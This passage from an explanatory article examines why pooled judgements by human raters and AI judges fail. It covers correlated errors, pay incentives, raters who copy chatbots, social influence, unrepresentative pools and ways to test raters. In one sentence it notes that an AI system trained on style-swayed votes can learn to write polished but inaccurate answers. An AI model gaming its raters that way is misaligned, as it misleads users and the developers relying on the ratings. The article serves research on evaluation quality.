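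The models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Kohli tried weighting the votes in several ways, with little success. Using models from different companies didn't make their errors independent either, as the two models in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

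Some of these shared errors may not be errors. On the 51 pairs where all nine models were wrong, an average of 35% of the people had chosen the same answer as the models, and people disagreed widely on most of those pairs. Kohli's measurements are strong evidence that AI judges depart from the human majority together, but weaker evidence about how often they share a mistake of fact.

Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent ones on the three ChaosNLI sets. The formula then gives correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the AI judges. Kohli suggests that the lack of independence is specific to AI models, but the human figures are weak evidence for that.

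Kohli didn't track individual raters from item to item. The ten labels for each item were drawn at random from the overall proportions of the 100 answers, as if raters were interchangeable, so the method can't detect when particular people tend to make the same mistakes. Ten raters who had all learned the task from the same flawed guide might be worth far fewer than four independent raters.

The choice of gold label is a more serious problem. Kohli counted the most common human answer as correct, so a human majority could never be scored as wrong. In the example of clear and misleading claims, the same method would take the popular wrong answer to each misleading claim as the gold label. The raters would then appear to be 80% accurate on every claim, with uncorrelated errors, and ten of them would appear equivalent to ten independent raters. Measured against the truth, their errors have a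 correlation of 0.26, and ten raters are equivalent to about three independent ones. The method therefore misses the shared errors that put a ceiling on the majority's accuracy. Kohli's human figures reflect how much people's disagreement varies from item to item, and we don't know how often the 100 people were wrong together.

Adding more AI judges barely changes the result. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on items from the same three datasets and found that they were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 independent votes. A developer may instead want to know how opinion divides, for instance 60% to 30% to 10%, rather than which answer is most popular. For that purpose, the 32 models' votes matched the human proportions about as closely as the answers of two to four randomly chosen people would. Li, Yu and Li extrapolate that an unlimited number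 of similar models would be worth no more than four people. The effective number therefore depends on what the developer is trying to estimate, and one calculated for right and wrong answers may not apply to a survey of opinion.

### What voting removes and what it leaves

Raters can share one kind of error but not another, and a vote will then correct only some of their mistakes. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, asked 24 geoinformatics students to find small solar panels in aerial photographs of Israel's Negev desert. Half the students were grouped in threes but worked separately, and a panel counted as found if at least two of the three marked it. In the other groups of three, one student marked the panels, a second corrected the result, and a third corrected it again. The researchers compared both sets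 of results with gold labels that several experts had agreed on.

Independent voting produced fewer false detections than sequential review. Its precision, the share of marked objects that were solar panels, was about three percentage points higher. Recall, the share of real panels that the teams found, did not differ significantly between the two methods, and neither kind of team found significantly more panels than individuals did. Under every arrangement, students missed real panels more often than they marked false ones.

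A likely explanation is that false detections were mostly individual mistakes and misses were mostly shared. One student might mistake a water heater for a solar panel, but two out of three will seldom pick the same heater, so the vote removes it. A real panel in deep shadow is hard for everyone to see. If each student had independently found 80% of the panels, a two-out-of-three vote would have found about 90%. There was no clear gain, which suggests that the students were overlooking the same panels. With only four teams in each arrangement, though, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest improvement in recall, and the difference in precision only just reached statistical significance.

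## Why paid raters make the same mistakes

The students who overlooked the same solar panels were looking at the same photographs. Paid raters also share instructions, a pay scheme and a screen layout, and some use the same AI assistant. Any of these can harm a pooled judgement if it pushes many raters towards the same wrong answer.

### Ambiguous instructions

When instructions leave a word such as "better" undefined, raters have to decide what it means. The developer can at least see that something is wrong when raters choose different meanings and disagree. But if nearly all of them take "better" to mean "more pleasant to read" when the developer meant "more accurate", they will agree, and the ratings will show no sign of the problem.

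Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, studied the public preference comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 project, which let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. On about 26% of the comparisons, at most three of eight highly ranked reward models agreed with the rater. The reward models are a doubtful standard, since they learned from preference data too. The researchers then showed 160 of the comparisons to three new raters and asked them to explain their choices. Where the new raters disagreed, their explanations suggested that 37% of cases came from different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% from different criteria, 28% from differences in taste, such as where to go on holiday, and only 2% from mislabelling.

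So most of the ambiguity in these cases showed up as disagreement among raters. The rating form is a more likely source of shared error. The original raters had to prefer one of the two answers, whereas the new raters could also choose "both are bad". They usually chose it because both answers contained harmful suggestions (39%) or because both were false or irrelevant (36%). When both answers are bad, requiring more raters to pick one only adds votes for a bad answer.

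A "both are bad" option removes that problem. Definitions and worked examples can reduce disagreement about criteria and thresholds, but the developer has to get them right, because a mistake in a clear instruction affects every rater.

### Time pressure and pay per task

Suppose a developer pays 50 cents per comparison. Skimming the two answers takes one minute, while reading them and checking their facts takes four, so a rater earns $30 an hour by skimming and $7.50 by checking. Every rater has the same incentive, so many will skip the fact-checking and make errors on the same kind of answer, the kind that sounds right but is wrong. A tight time limit has the same effect, even on raters who would rather check.

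*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, suggests that such pressure is common. More than half of the workers given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The median pay was $15 an hour, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. The union has an interest in publicising bad conditions, and it asked workers about accuracy rather than measuring it. Still, the workers are well placed to know when they are rushing. Longer time limits and hourly pay would remove the reward for skipping checks, but hourly pay alone would not give workers a reason to do them.

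Some raters stop trying. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, quotes a contractor who has rated answers for several AI companies. The contractor either chooses at random or deliberately picks the worst answer, and doubts that this matters much when hundreds of others rate the same prompt.

For the random choices, that is roughly right. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless rater as someone who treats some comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If raters are careful half the time, and right on 80% of the comparisons they treat carefully, their accuracy is

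0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

That accuracy is low for one rater, but if the errors are independent, a majority of 41 such raters is right over 97% of the time. The errors may not be independent, though, because instead of choosing at random, a bored rater may pick the longer answer, which is just as quick and feels more like doing the job.

### Length, fluency and confident tone

Raters who can't or won't check an answer can still judge how it is written. Length, fluency and a confident tone are reasonable clues to accuracy when a person wrote the answer, since people who know a subject can usually say more about it. They are weaker clues when an AI system wrote it, because it can write a false answer as fluently as a true one.

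Suppose raters again check half the comparisons and are right on 80% of those, but now choose the more polished answer in the other half. The polished answer is the right one in four comparisons out of five. A rater's accuracy is 90% when the polished answer is right (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) and 40% when it is wrong (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0).

| What raters do when they don't check | 1 rater | 9 raters | 41 raters |
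|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 65% | 83% | over 97% |
| Choose the more polished answer | 80% | 85% | 82% |

Raters who judge answers by their polish are individually much more accurate than the coin-flippers, so a developer who tested raters one at a time against gold labels would prefer them. But a large pool of them does much worse than a large pool of coin-flippers, because they all choose the false answer whenever it is the more polished one.

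Experiments show that readers rely on such cues. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had AI models write answers in a more or less assertive style, and found that assertiveness made factual errors harder for raters to spot. The raters' overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The models are long out of date, but these findings concern how people judge answers.

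Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect of length in *What large language models know and what people think they know*. People who read a model's answers with its usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

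A developer can apply that remedy to the answers that raters compare, or match the two answers in length and tone so that raters can't use style to choose between them. Asking raters about factual errors separately from overall quality is worth doing but is not enough, because tone also affected the error reports in Hosking's experiment. If the differences in style remain, an AI system trained on the votes can learn to write polished answers that are inaccurate.

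### Seeing other people's answers

Raters can see one another's judgements in a review queue, on a screen showing the current average, or in a project's chat channel. Cox describes contractors who check other contractors' work for signs of AI use. Many post suspicious examples in a shared channel and ask, "Is this AI?" According to one contractor, the answer is usually yes. Reviewers who have read that reply can no longer judge the example independently.

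Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) ran the best-known experiment on this, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006 (the answer was 198). Each student sat alone and gave five estimates per question, earning money for each one that was close to the truth. Between estimates, the students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing.

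When students saw others' estimates, the spread of their estimates shrank greatly, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The right answer also lay closer to the edge of the range. An observer working outward from the middle had to include roughly one more estimate at each end to capture it than in groups that saw no one else's estimates. The students nevertheless became more confident.

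If the spread of estimates shrinks while the error of their average stays the same, the individual estimates must have become more accurate on average. Take the three raters who guessed that an adult has 180, 200 and 250 bones, when the true number is 206. They see their average, 210, and each moves halfway towards it, to 195, 205 and 230. Their average squared error falls from 883 to 233, but the average is still 210 and still off by 4. Each rater has some reason to feel more confident, but the developer does not, and may mistake the closer agreement for confirmation.

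Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that influence can also improve a group's estimate. They randomly assigned people to decentralised networks, where everyone had equal influence, to centralised networks, where one person had far more than the rest, or to a control condition without communication. Group estimates became more accurate in the decentralised networks and less accurate in the centralised ones. Equal influence can help if people with good estimates keep them while others revise theirs, because the average then moves towards the better estimates.

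A reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 people complicates this. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, describe centralised influence with a simple formula:

group estimate = w × one person's estimate + (1 − w) × the average of everyone's estimates

Here w is the extra influence of the central person. A few wildly high estimates raise the average, and giving extra influence to a randomly chosen person, who is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers, lowers it again. In the experiments, centralised influence tended to help on questions that attracted such guesses and to hurt on the others. A developer therefore has little reason to let raters influence one another. A scale from 0 to 100 limits how far off a rating can be, and where wild guesses are possible, taking the median guards against them without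 raters seeing each other's answers.

The timing of discussion also matters. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* notes that people's votes improve when they revise them after seeing others' independent votes, but argues that seeing others' votes makes them worse if people haven't first committed to an answer independently. Discussion also works badly on the questions where a developer most needs help. In laboratory experiments with networked groups, *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found that a group's eventual accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to answer the question confidently but wrongly, as they might when asked whether red enrages bulls. Most of the learning was among people who had said they were undecided, which is an argument for offering raters a "don't know" option. A developer who wants discussion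 can record each rater's private answer first and keep it even if the rater later changes it.

### Raters who consult AI

When a rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and submits its choice, the judgement is the chatbot's. If five raters do this with the same chatbot, the developer has paid five people for one chatbot's opinion. Kohli found that AI models from different companies make many of the same errors, so using different chatbots helps less than it might seem to.

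Workers began using AI for paid online tasks soon after chatbots became popular. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, cite a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, used AI for a summarising task. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people and recorded their keystrokes and pasted text. They suspected that over 80% of participants on Mechanical Turk had AI help with written answers, compared with under 10% on Prolific, a rival marketplace. They could not confirm individual cases, and answering a survey differs from comparing AI answers. But the gap is so wide that a general estimate is a poor guide to any particular rater pool.

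When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, AI use fell, but the quality of the data also fell. They also asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, and none appeared to use it. But at most four of the 50 people in the comparison group had used it, so the difference could be due to chance.

Raters for leading models also use AI on their tasks. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor who admitted using it shared an apparent termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, a company that hired two of Cox's sources, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. The sources are anonymous, and the report mentions "tons" of people being caught among thousands but gives no rate, so it establishes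 that the practice exists but not how common it is.

It is hard to catch raters who use chatbots to do their work. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. Xu and Malkin cite research in which people did only slightly better than chance at recognising AI text. If a rater only clicks on the answer a chatbot selected, there is no wording to inspect.

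Some developers show raters AI suggestions on purpose. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 raters to tag passages from community conversations by theme, with or without suggested tags from an AI model. The suggestions saved no time, though this may be partly because of an extra question about their quality. Raters who saw them generally felt more confident, and their pooled labels moved much closer to the AI's. When the researchers used those labels as the gold standard for testing the AI, its measured performance rose, which shows that a developer can inflate an AI system's score by letting raters see its answers first. The experiment can't show whether the labels became more or less accurate, because the themes were partly a matter of interpretation.

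Using AI will often make raters more accurate. Suppose nine raters are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, and some of them start copying an AI system that is right 85% of the time.

| Raters who copy the AI | Average accuracy of the nine | Accuracy of their majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 75% | 90% |
| 4 | 77% | 87% |
| 5 to 8 | 78% to 83% | 85% |
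| 9 | 85% | 85% |

Each additional rater who copies the AI raises the average accuracy of the nine raters. The accuracy of their majority vote rises at first, because the AI's answers are like those of one good extra rater, but then falls, because the copiers all vote the same way. Once five raters copy the AI, the majority answer is always the AI's.

The reply is stronger if the AI is right 95% of the time, because nine raters who copied it would then be more accurate than nine independent raters. But the developer could have asked the AI directly for much less money. And if the raters' job is to find the AI's mistakes, answers copied from the AI won't help, however accurate they are.

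### Paying for careful rating

Developers commonly have an expert check a sample of each rater's work. Liu and colleagues argue that this works poorly for preference comparisons, because a careful rater may legitimately prefer a different answer from the expert. They propose giving each rater some comparisons twice to see whether they choose the same answer. A rater who flips a coin will do so half the time, while a careful rater who has a 90% chance of choosing answer A will do so 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

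Checking whether each rater is self-consistent requires no gold labels, and it would identify the PRISM rater who gave one greeting three very different scores. But it would not detect shortcuts that many raters share. A rater who always picks the longer answer is consistent, and one who consults a chatbot will be about as consistent as the chatbot.

Liu and colleagues also worked out how to tie pay to such checks. The developer loses something because it has to infer raters' care from a sample. If pay rises in proportion to the measured quality, checking four times as many items cuts that loss to about a quarter. With an all-or-nothing bonus, the same extra checking cuts it to slightly less than half. Both schemes encourage whatever the check measures, which for repeated comparisons is consistency.

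Ordinary users who compare two answers in a chatbot are harder to monitor, since the company doesn't choose their questions and can't add test questions. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) suggest taking one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, a user who picks it 50% of the time is probably clicking at random. But if the stronger model also writes longer answers, a user who just prefers longer answers will look attentive.

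A developer without gold labels may pay raters for agreeing with each other instead. This can discourage random clicking. If raters have no idea what the others will say, reading carefully and answering honestly may be their best way to match them. But a rater who knows the right answer and can guess the popular mistake can earn more by repeating the mistake. Suppose a rater knows that bulls don't react to the colour red, but expects 80% of the others to say that they do. If the bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague is 10 cents, the rater can expect to earn 8 cents by repeating the myth and 2 cents by telling the truth. Dismissing raters who often disagree with the others creates the same incentive.

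Without the bonus, if each of nine raters independently had a 20% chance of answering a misleading claim correctly, 87% of such claims would get at least one correct answer. The majority would still usually be wrong, but the disagreement would give the developer a reason to ask an expert. If informed raters give the majority's answer to earn the bonus, the vote becomes unanimous and the developer loses that reason.

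Paying raters for matching gold labels avoids this, provided that the labels come from somebody who knows the answers and the test includes misleading items. If the test included only clear claims, a rater who believes every popular myth would earn as much as one who believes none.

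## Rater pools that differ from the truth or from the public

Raters who are well paid, work alone and read every answer carefully can still give a misleading pooled judgement because of who they are. They may err in the same direction on a question of fact, or hold different views from the public on a question about public opinion, and these two problems need different remedies.

### How a shared lean limits the average

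Suppose raters estimate what percentage of patients get a certain side effect from a medicine. The true figure is 30%, but the average estimate in the rater pool is 35%, perhaps because news reports exaggerate the danger. The pool has a lean of 5 points, which statisticians call bias. Individual estimates vary around 35% with a standard deviation of 20 points, so each one has three parts:

estimate = true value + lean + personal deviation

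If n raters deviate independently, the variance of their average deviation is the individual variance divided by n. The lean is the same for everyone, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Squaring the error of the average, and taking the mean over many possible groups of n raters, gives

mean squared error = lean² + variance / n

The cross term vanishes because personal deviations are zero on average. The square root of the result is the typical error.

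| Number of raters | Lean² | Variance / n | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 400 | 20.6 |
| 16 | 25 | 25 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 25 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 1,600 | 25 | 0.25 | 5.02 |

A pool of 1,600 raters costs a hundred times as much as a pool of 16, and its typical error is about two points lower. A single expert with a lean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 4 has a typical error of √(9 + 16) = 5 points. The pool's typical error approaches 5 as raters are added but always stays above it, so no number of these raters will be more accurate than that expert.

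Recruiting raters whose leans differ can help, but only if the leans are in opposite directions. If the developer takes 800 raters from this pool and 800 from an equally varied pool that leans 3 points too low, the combined lean is 1 point, and the typical error falls to about 1.1.

As with other shared errors, a developer can detect the lean only by comparing the raters' answers with gold labels, the known answers for some items. If the raters average 5 points too high on those items, the developer can subtract 5 from their other averages, but that assumes the lean is the same for every item. If the raters guess 10 points too high for rare side effects and are right on average about common ones, subtracting 5 leaves the estimates for rare ones 5 points too high and makes those for common ones 5 points too low.

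A small group of raters can also lean one way by chance. Suppose the standard deviation of 20 combines stable personal leans, with a standard deviation of 12, and variation from item to item, with a standard deviation of 16 (12² + 16² = 20²). If the same 16 raters judge every item, their personal leans will typically shift the group's average by 12/√16 = 3 points, and judging more items won't remove that shift.

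Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* how this can make an evaluation look more certain than it is. They resampled real ratings to simulate two AI systems, then randomly altered 30% of one system's answers. In one dataset, the same raters had judged all 20 comments in a batch. When the analysis ignored who had rated what, 500 ratings seemed enough to tell the systems apart by accuracy, but when it kept each batch's raters together, the smallest sufficient number they tried was 2,500.

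### Who the raters were

A developer who wants the public's opinion needs to know how its raters differ from the public. Some early projects published a few details about their raters. OpenAI surveyed its raters for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and for the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) also gives the InstructGPT demographic figures. In *LaMDA* (2022), Google described the people who rated its chatbot's safety. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies develop their models, gives the demographic figures for Anthropic's 2022 assistant.

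| Project | Raters | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | 21 who answered a survey | More likely to be White and American |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40, of whom 19 answered a survey | 53% Southeast Asian, 32% White |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Online workers in the US | 68% White; about 80% aged 45 or younger; over 70% with a degree |
| LaMDA's safety ratings, 2022 | 116 in the US | 77% with a college degree; 4% aged 65 or older |

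None of these pools resembles the world's population, and the US pools contain few older people. More recent reports often give less information about the raters. According to *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention only that several data work platforms hire and manage the workers.

Some evidence suggests that the resulting systems also favour particular groups. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models trained on human feedback most closely match the views of wealthier, educated and politically liberal Americans. The raters may not be the cause, because opinions also enter a system through the developer's instructions and the text it was trained on before anyone rated its answers. An unrepresentative pool distorts the result only if the missing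 people would have judged differently.

### Whether different people judge differently

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the US how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five had anti-Black content, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including a standard set that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

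The higher people scored on the racial-beliefs scale, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation between raters (0.57² ≈ 0.33). Conservative politics correlated with those ratings at −0.44. Race mattered less: Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters 3.59. For the posts in African American English, the correlation between the scale and ratings of racism was only 0.09. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found those posts.

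In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. People who scored high on the racial-beliefs scale again found anti-Black posts less racist. This time conservatives also rated posts in African American English as clearly more offensive and more racist than liberals did. A developer who balanced a pool only by race could still get skewed ratings if the raters' beliefs were unbalanced.

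Sap and colleagues then looked for the same tilt in Perspective API, a widely used commercial system for detecting toxic comments. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racial-beliefs scale, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence that the system had learned one group's view.

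Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings per item than is usual. They had 123 US raters of varied age, gender and ethnicity each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They then excluded 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a "yes" to any counted as a verdict of unsafe. About 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

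Google's own safety experts also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%. With 104 votes per conversation, individual raters' mistakes should mostly cancel out, so this one-sided gap suggests that the two groups applied different standards. It does not show whose standard was better, because the experts wrote the guidelines for such ratings and may have known the company's policy better than the raters without being better judges of what the public finds unsafe.

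Preferences between AI systems also vary with who is asked. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the dataset with the inconsistently rated greeting. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models and scored the answers on a sliding scale. They chose their own topics, so the make-up of the pool also affected what the models were asked. Older people, for example, talked more about elections and travel.

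When Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models by region, one placed seven ranks lower in Asia than overall, and another placed seven ranks higher in Africa. Some of this movement is probably chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. All of the models are now obsolete, but the method shows how the choice of raters can affect other people.

The researchers let small groups of participants choose one model for everyone, then measured how well the choice suited the rest. Models chosen by 100 American men tended to suit the US sample less well than models chosen by 100 people from the whole sample. Models chosen by 100 white Americans suited the sample as a whole slightly better, but suited non-white participants worse. Better sampling can't produce a model that everyone prefers, because people's preferences differ. Even the most popular model in the US sample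 had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared beside three others.

Newer datasets cover more countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes preference comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who judged by their own opinions instead of a developer's criteria. Country may still be a crude guide to what people think. In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a cross-cultural study of attitudes to AI for emotional support, differences between countries accounted for only 4% to 6% of the variation after adjusting for demographics. The study concludes that demographics matter more than country. However, much of the remaining variation could be between individuals with the same demographics, and people's attitudes in a survey may not predict how they rate AI answers.

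### Reweighting a pool by group

A developer can correct some imbalances after collecting the ratings. Suppose half the public is under 45, but 80 of a developer's 100 raters are under 45. The developer asks whether a joke is offensive. Of the 80 younger raters, 32 (40%) say yes, and so do 14 of the 20 older ones (70%). That makes 46 votes out of 100, so the joke counts as acceptable by majority vote.

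To reweight the votes, the developer divides each group's share of the public by its share of the pool. A younger rater's vote then counts for 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and an older rater's for 0.5/0.2 = 2.5:

(32 × 0.625 + 14 × 2.5) / 100 = (20 + 35) / 100 = 55%

The majority now finds the joke offensive. Coyne thinks this kind of weighting can make sense when raters supply evidence or have the authority to decide, but probably not when they only extend the developer's judgement.

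The correction makes the result less steady, because it rests heavily on 20 people. The effective number of raters is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000 / 156.25 = 64

If the pool has no older raters, the developer has none of their votes to weight. The developer could ask the younger raters to guess what older people would say, but people can share a false picture of a group. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* cites work by Terracciano and colleagues (2005) in which people agreed about the typical character of a nation, but their descriptions didn't match the average traits of its people. PRISM also leaves out a whole group, because it includes only people who speak English.

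Reweighting also fails if volunteers differ from the rest of their group. Suppose 70% of older people would find the joke offensive, but those who sign up for online work are harder to shock, and only 8 of the 20 older raters (40%) object. The result is 40% with or without weights, while the true public figure is 55%.

Weighting can also increase the error. Suppose older people in general are no more offended than younger ones, so the true figure is 40%. If the developer recruited its 20 older raters through a campaign against online abuse, 14 of them might object. The unweighted result would then be 46%, or 6 points too high, and the weighted result would be 55%, or 15 points too high.

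A developer can reduce this risk by weighting raters by the characteristics that best predict their answers. Sap and colleagues' results suggest including political beliefs when weighting ratings of racism, if a reliable survey shows how common those beliefs are. Matching a few census categories is not enough. Kirk and colleagues matched their US and UK samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, but every participant was still someone who does paid tasks on Prolific.

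### Disagreement as error or as variation

Reweighting assumes that a dissenting vote reflects a real difference of opinion, whereas traditional labelling assumes that each item has one right answer and that dissent from the majority is noise. The traditional assumption is reasonable for a question such as whether Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, since a rater who says no has made a mistake.

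Other researchers want to keep the disagreement. Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued that it often shows an item is ambiguous. Plank (2022) coined the term "human label variation" for cases where people have valid reasons to choose different labels. Davani and colleagues (2022) warned that majority voting can erase systematic differences between raters. They trained a model to predict each rater's answer separately, which, according to Aroyo and colleagues, improved its performance on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech.

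Disagreement in a single dataset can reflect both valid interpretations and mistakes. Suppose raters read "Some of the guests left early" and must say whether it follows that some guests stayed. A rater who takes "some" to mean "some but not all" will say yes. One who takes it to mean "at least some" will say the sentence doesn't settle it. A third, who misreads "left" as "arrived", might conclude that nobody stayed. A developer who keeps only the majority answer discards a valid interpretation, but one who keeps every answer also keeps the third rater's mistake.

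### Telling them apart

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate mistakes from valid differences by asking raters to reconsider. They used 500 pairs of sentences from ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 human labels per item. Four people trained in computational linguistics decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, 1,933 in all.

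At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense, including their own, without being shown who wrote it. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still approved of their own explanation.

According to the first sentence of one pair, newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. According to the second, they can cost as much as $5. Two raters judged that the first sentence left the second open, one that the second followed from the first, and one that the two contradicted each other. On a second look, the raters who had chosen "followed" and "contradicted" rejected their own explanations, so only "left open" remained of the three possible labels.

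The raters did not stand by 221 of their 1,933 explanations, and they found mistakes of their own on 188 of the 500 items. But much of the disagreement remained, and the average number of different labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It rose to 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only labels whose explanations at least two of the other three raters accepted. Part of the rise to 0.69 is automatic, because discarding answers that other raters reject is bound to increase agreement.

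The experiment also shows why a developer shouldn't simply delete unpopular answers. When the researchers ranked the labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 raters had chosen them, only 35 of the 100 least popular were errors, and somebody still stood by the other 65. Ranking the labels by how many approvals they received from the other three raters worked better, with 47 errors among the lowest 100, probably because those raters had read the explanations.

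Chew and colleagues used the same data to test whether each item in the task has one right answer or several. If raters disagree mostly because some items are hard, the chance that one rater accepts another's explanation should depend mainly on the item, but if they interpret the task differently, it should also depend on who is judging whom. The rater judging the explanation mattered slightly more than the item (variances of 1.16 and 0.94 in their statistical model), and some pairs of raters were consistently more willing than others to accept each other's reasoning. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is better described as a matter of individual interpretation than as having a single right answer.

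That conclusion rests on only four raters. As Chew and colleagues acknowledge, two raters may also agree because they share a bad habit, such as judging sentences by how many words they have in common. Asking raters again has the same weakness, because people who believe a myth will stand by it and approve of explanations that repeat it. Raters who read one another's explanations may also change their minds just to conform. A developer therefore needs more than one check.

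| Check | Suggests an error | Suggests real variation | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same rater again | The rater changes the answer | The rater repeats it | A lasting misconception |
| Ask for an explanation | It misreads the text or relies on a false fact | It rests on a different meaning or value | Reasons that the rater made up afterwards |
| Ask several experts | They agree on a different answer | They also disagree | A lean that the experts share |

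Experts can settle factual questions such as whether bulls react to red, but not what the public finds offensive, and they may disagree on matters of professional judgement. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and market size. Before any adjustment, a small AI model gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time and as another only 2% of the time, which suggests that the two experts used very different standards.

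When the researchers adjusted the model to imitate each expert, adding that expert's stated criteria made it less accurate for seven of the nine. The model was small and dated, and a better one might have made better use of the criteria. But the experts wrote the criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have described how they thought they should judge rather than how they actually did. If experts still disagree after reading one another's reasons, the developer would do better to record the disagreement than to have one more expert break the tie.

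## Estimating which raters to trust

When one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority vote of all three is less accurate than the first rater alone. A developer who knows how accurate each rater is can avoid this by giving the better rater's vote more weight. The most direct way to measure each rater's accuracy is to test them.

### Test questions

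A developer can mix questions with gold labels into each rater's ordinary work and count how many the rater gets right. This is a good way to catch people who guess. Suppose half the applicants for a project guess and the other half are right 80% of the time, and the developer accepts anyone who gets at least 14 of 20 test questions right. About 91% of the careful applicants and 6% of the guessers pass, so guessers make up about 6% of those accepted.

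Twenty questions are too few to rank raters of similar ability. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 24% chance of getting 16 or more right, and one who is right 80% of the time has a 20% chance of getting 14 or fewer. Even with 100 questions, the first rater's score would typically be off by almost 5 percentage points.

Raters also leave before a developer has tested them properly. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance*, mention this turnover as a reason not to estimate individual accuracy at all. They analyse a rule that collects votes on an item until one answer leads by a fixed margin. The rule needs only the pool's average accuracy on that item. If raters are right 70% of the time and the margin is three votes, the rule picks the right answer about 93% of the time and needs 6.4 votes on average. A majority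 vote of nine raters is right 90% of the time. These figures assume that raters err independently.

A single test score also hides which mistakes a rater makes. An error table shows them separately:

| | Rater marks it abusive | Rater marks it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
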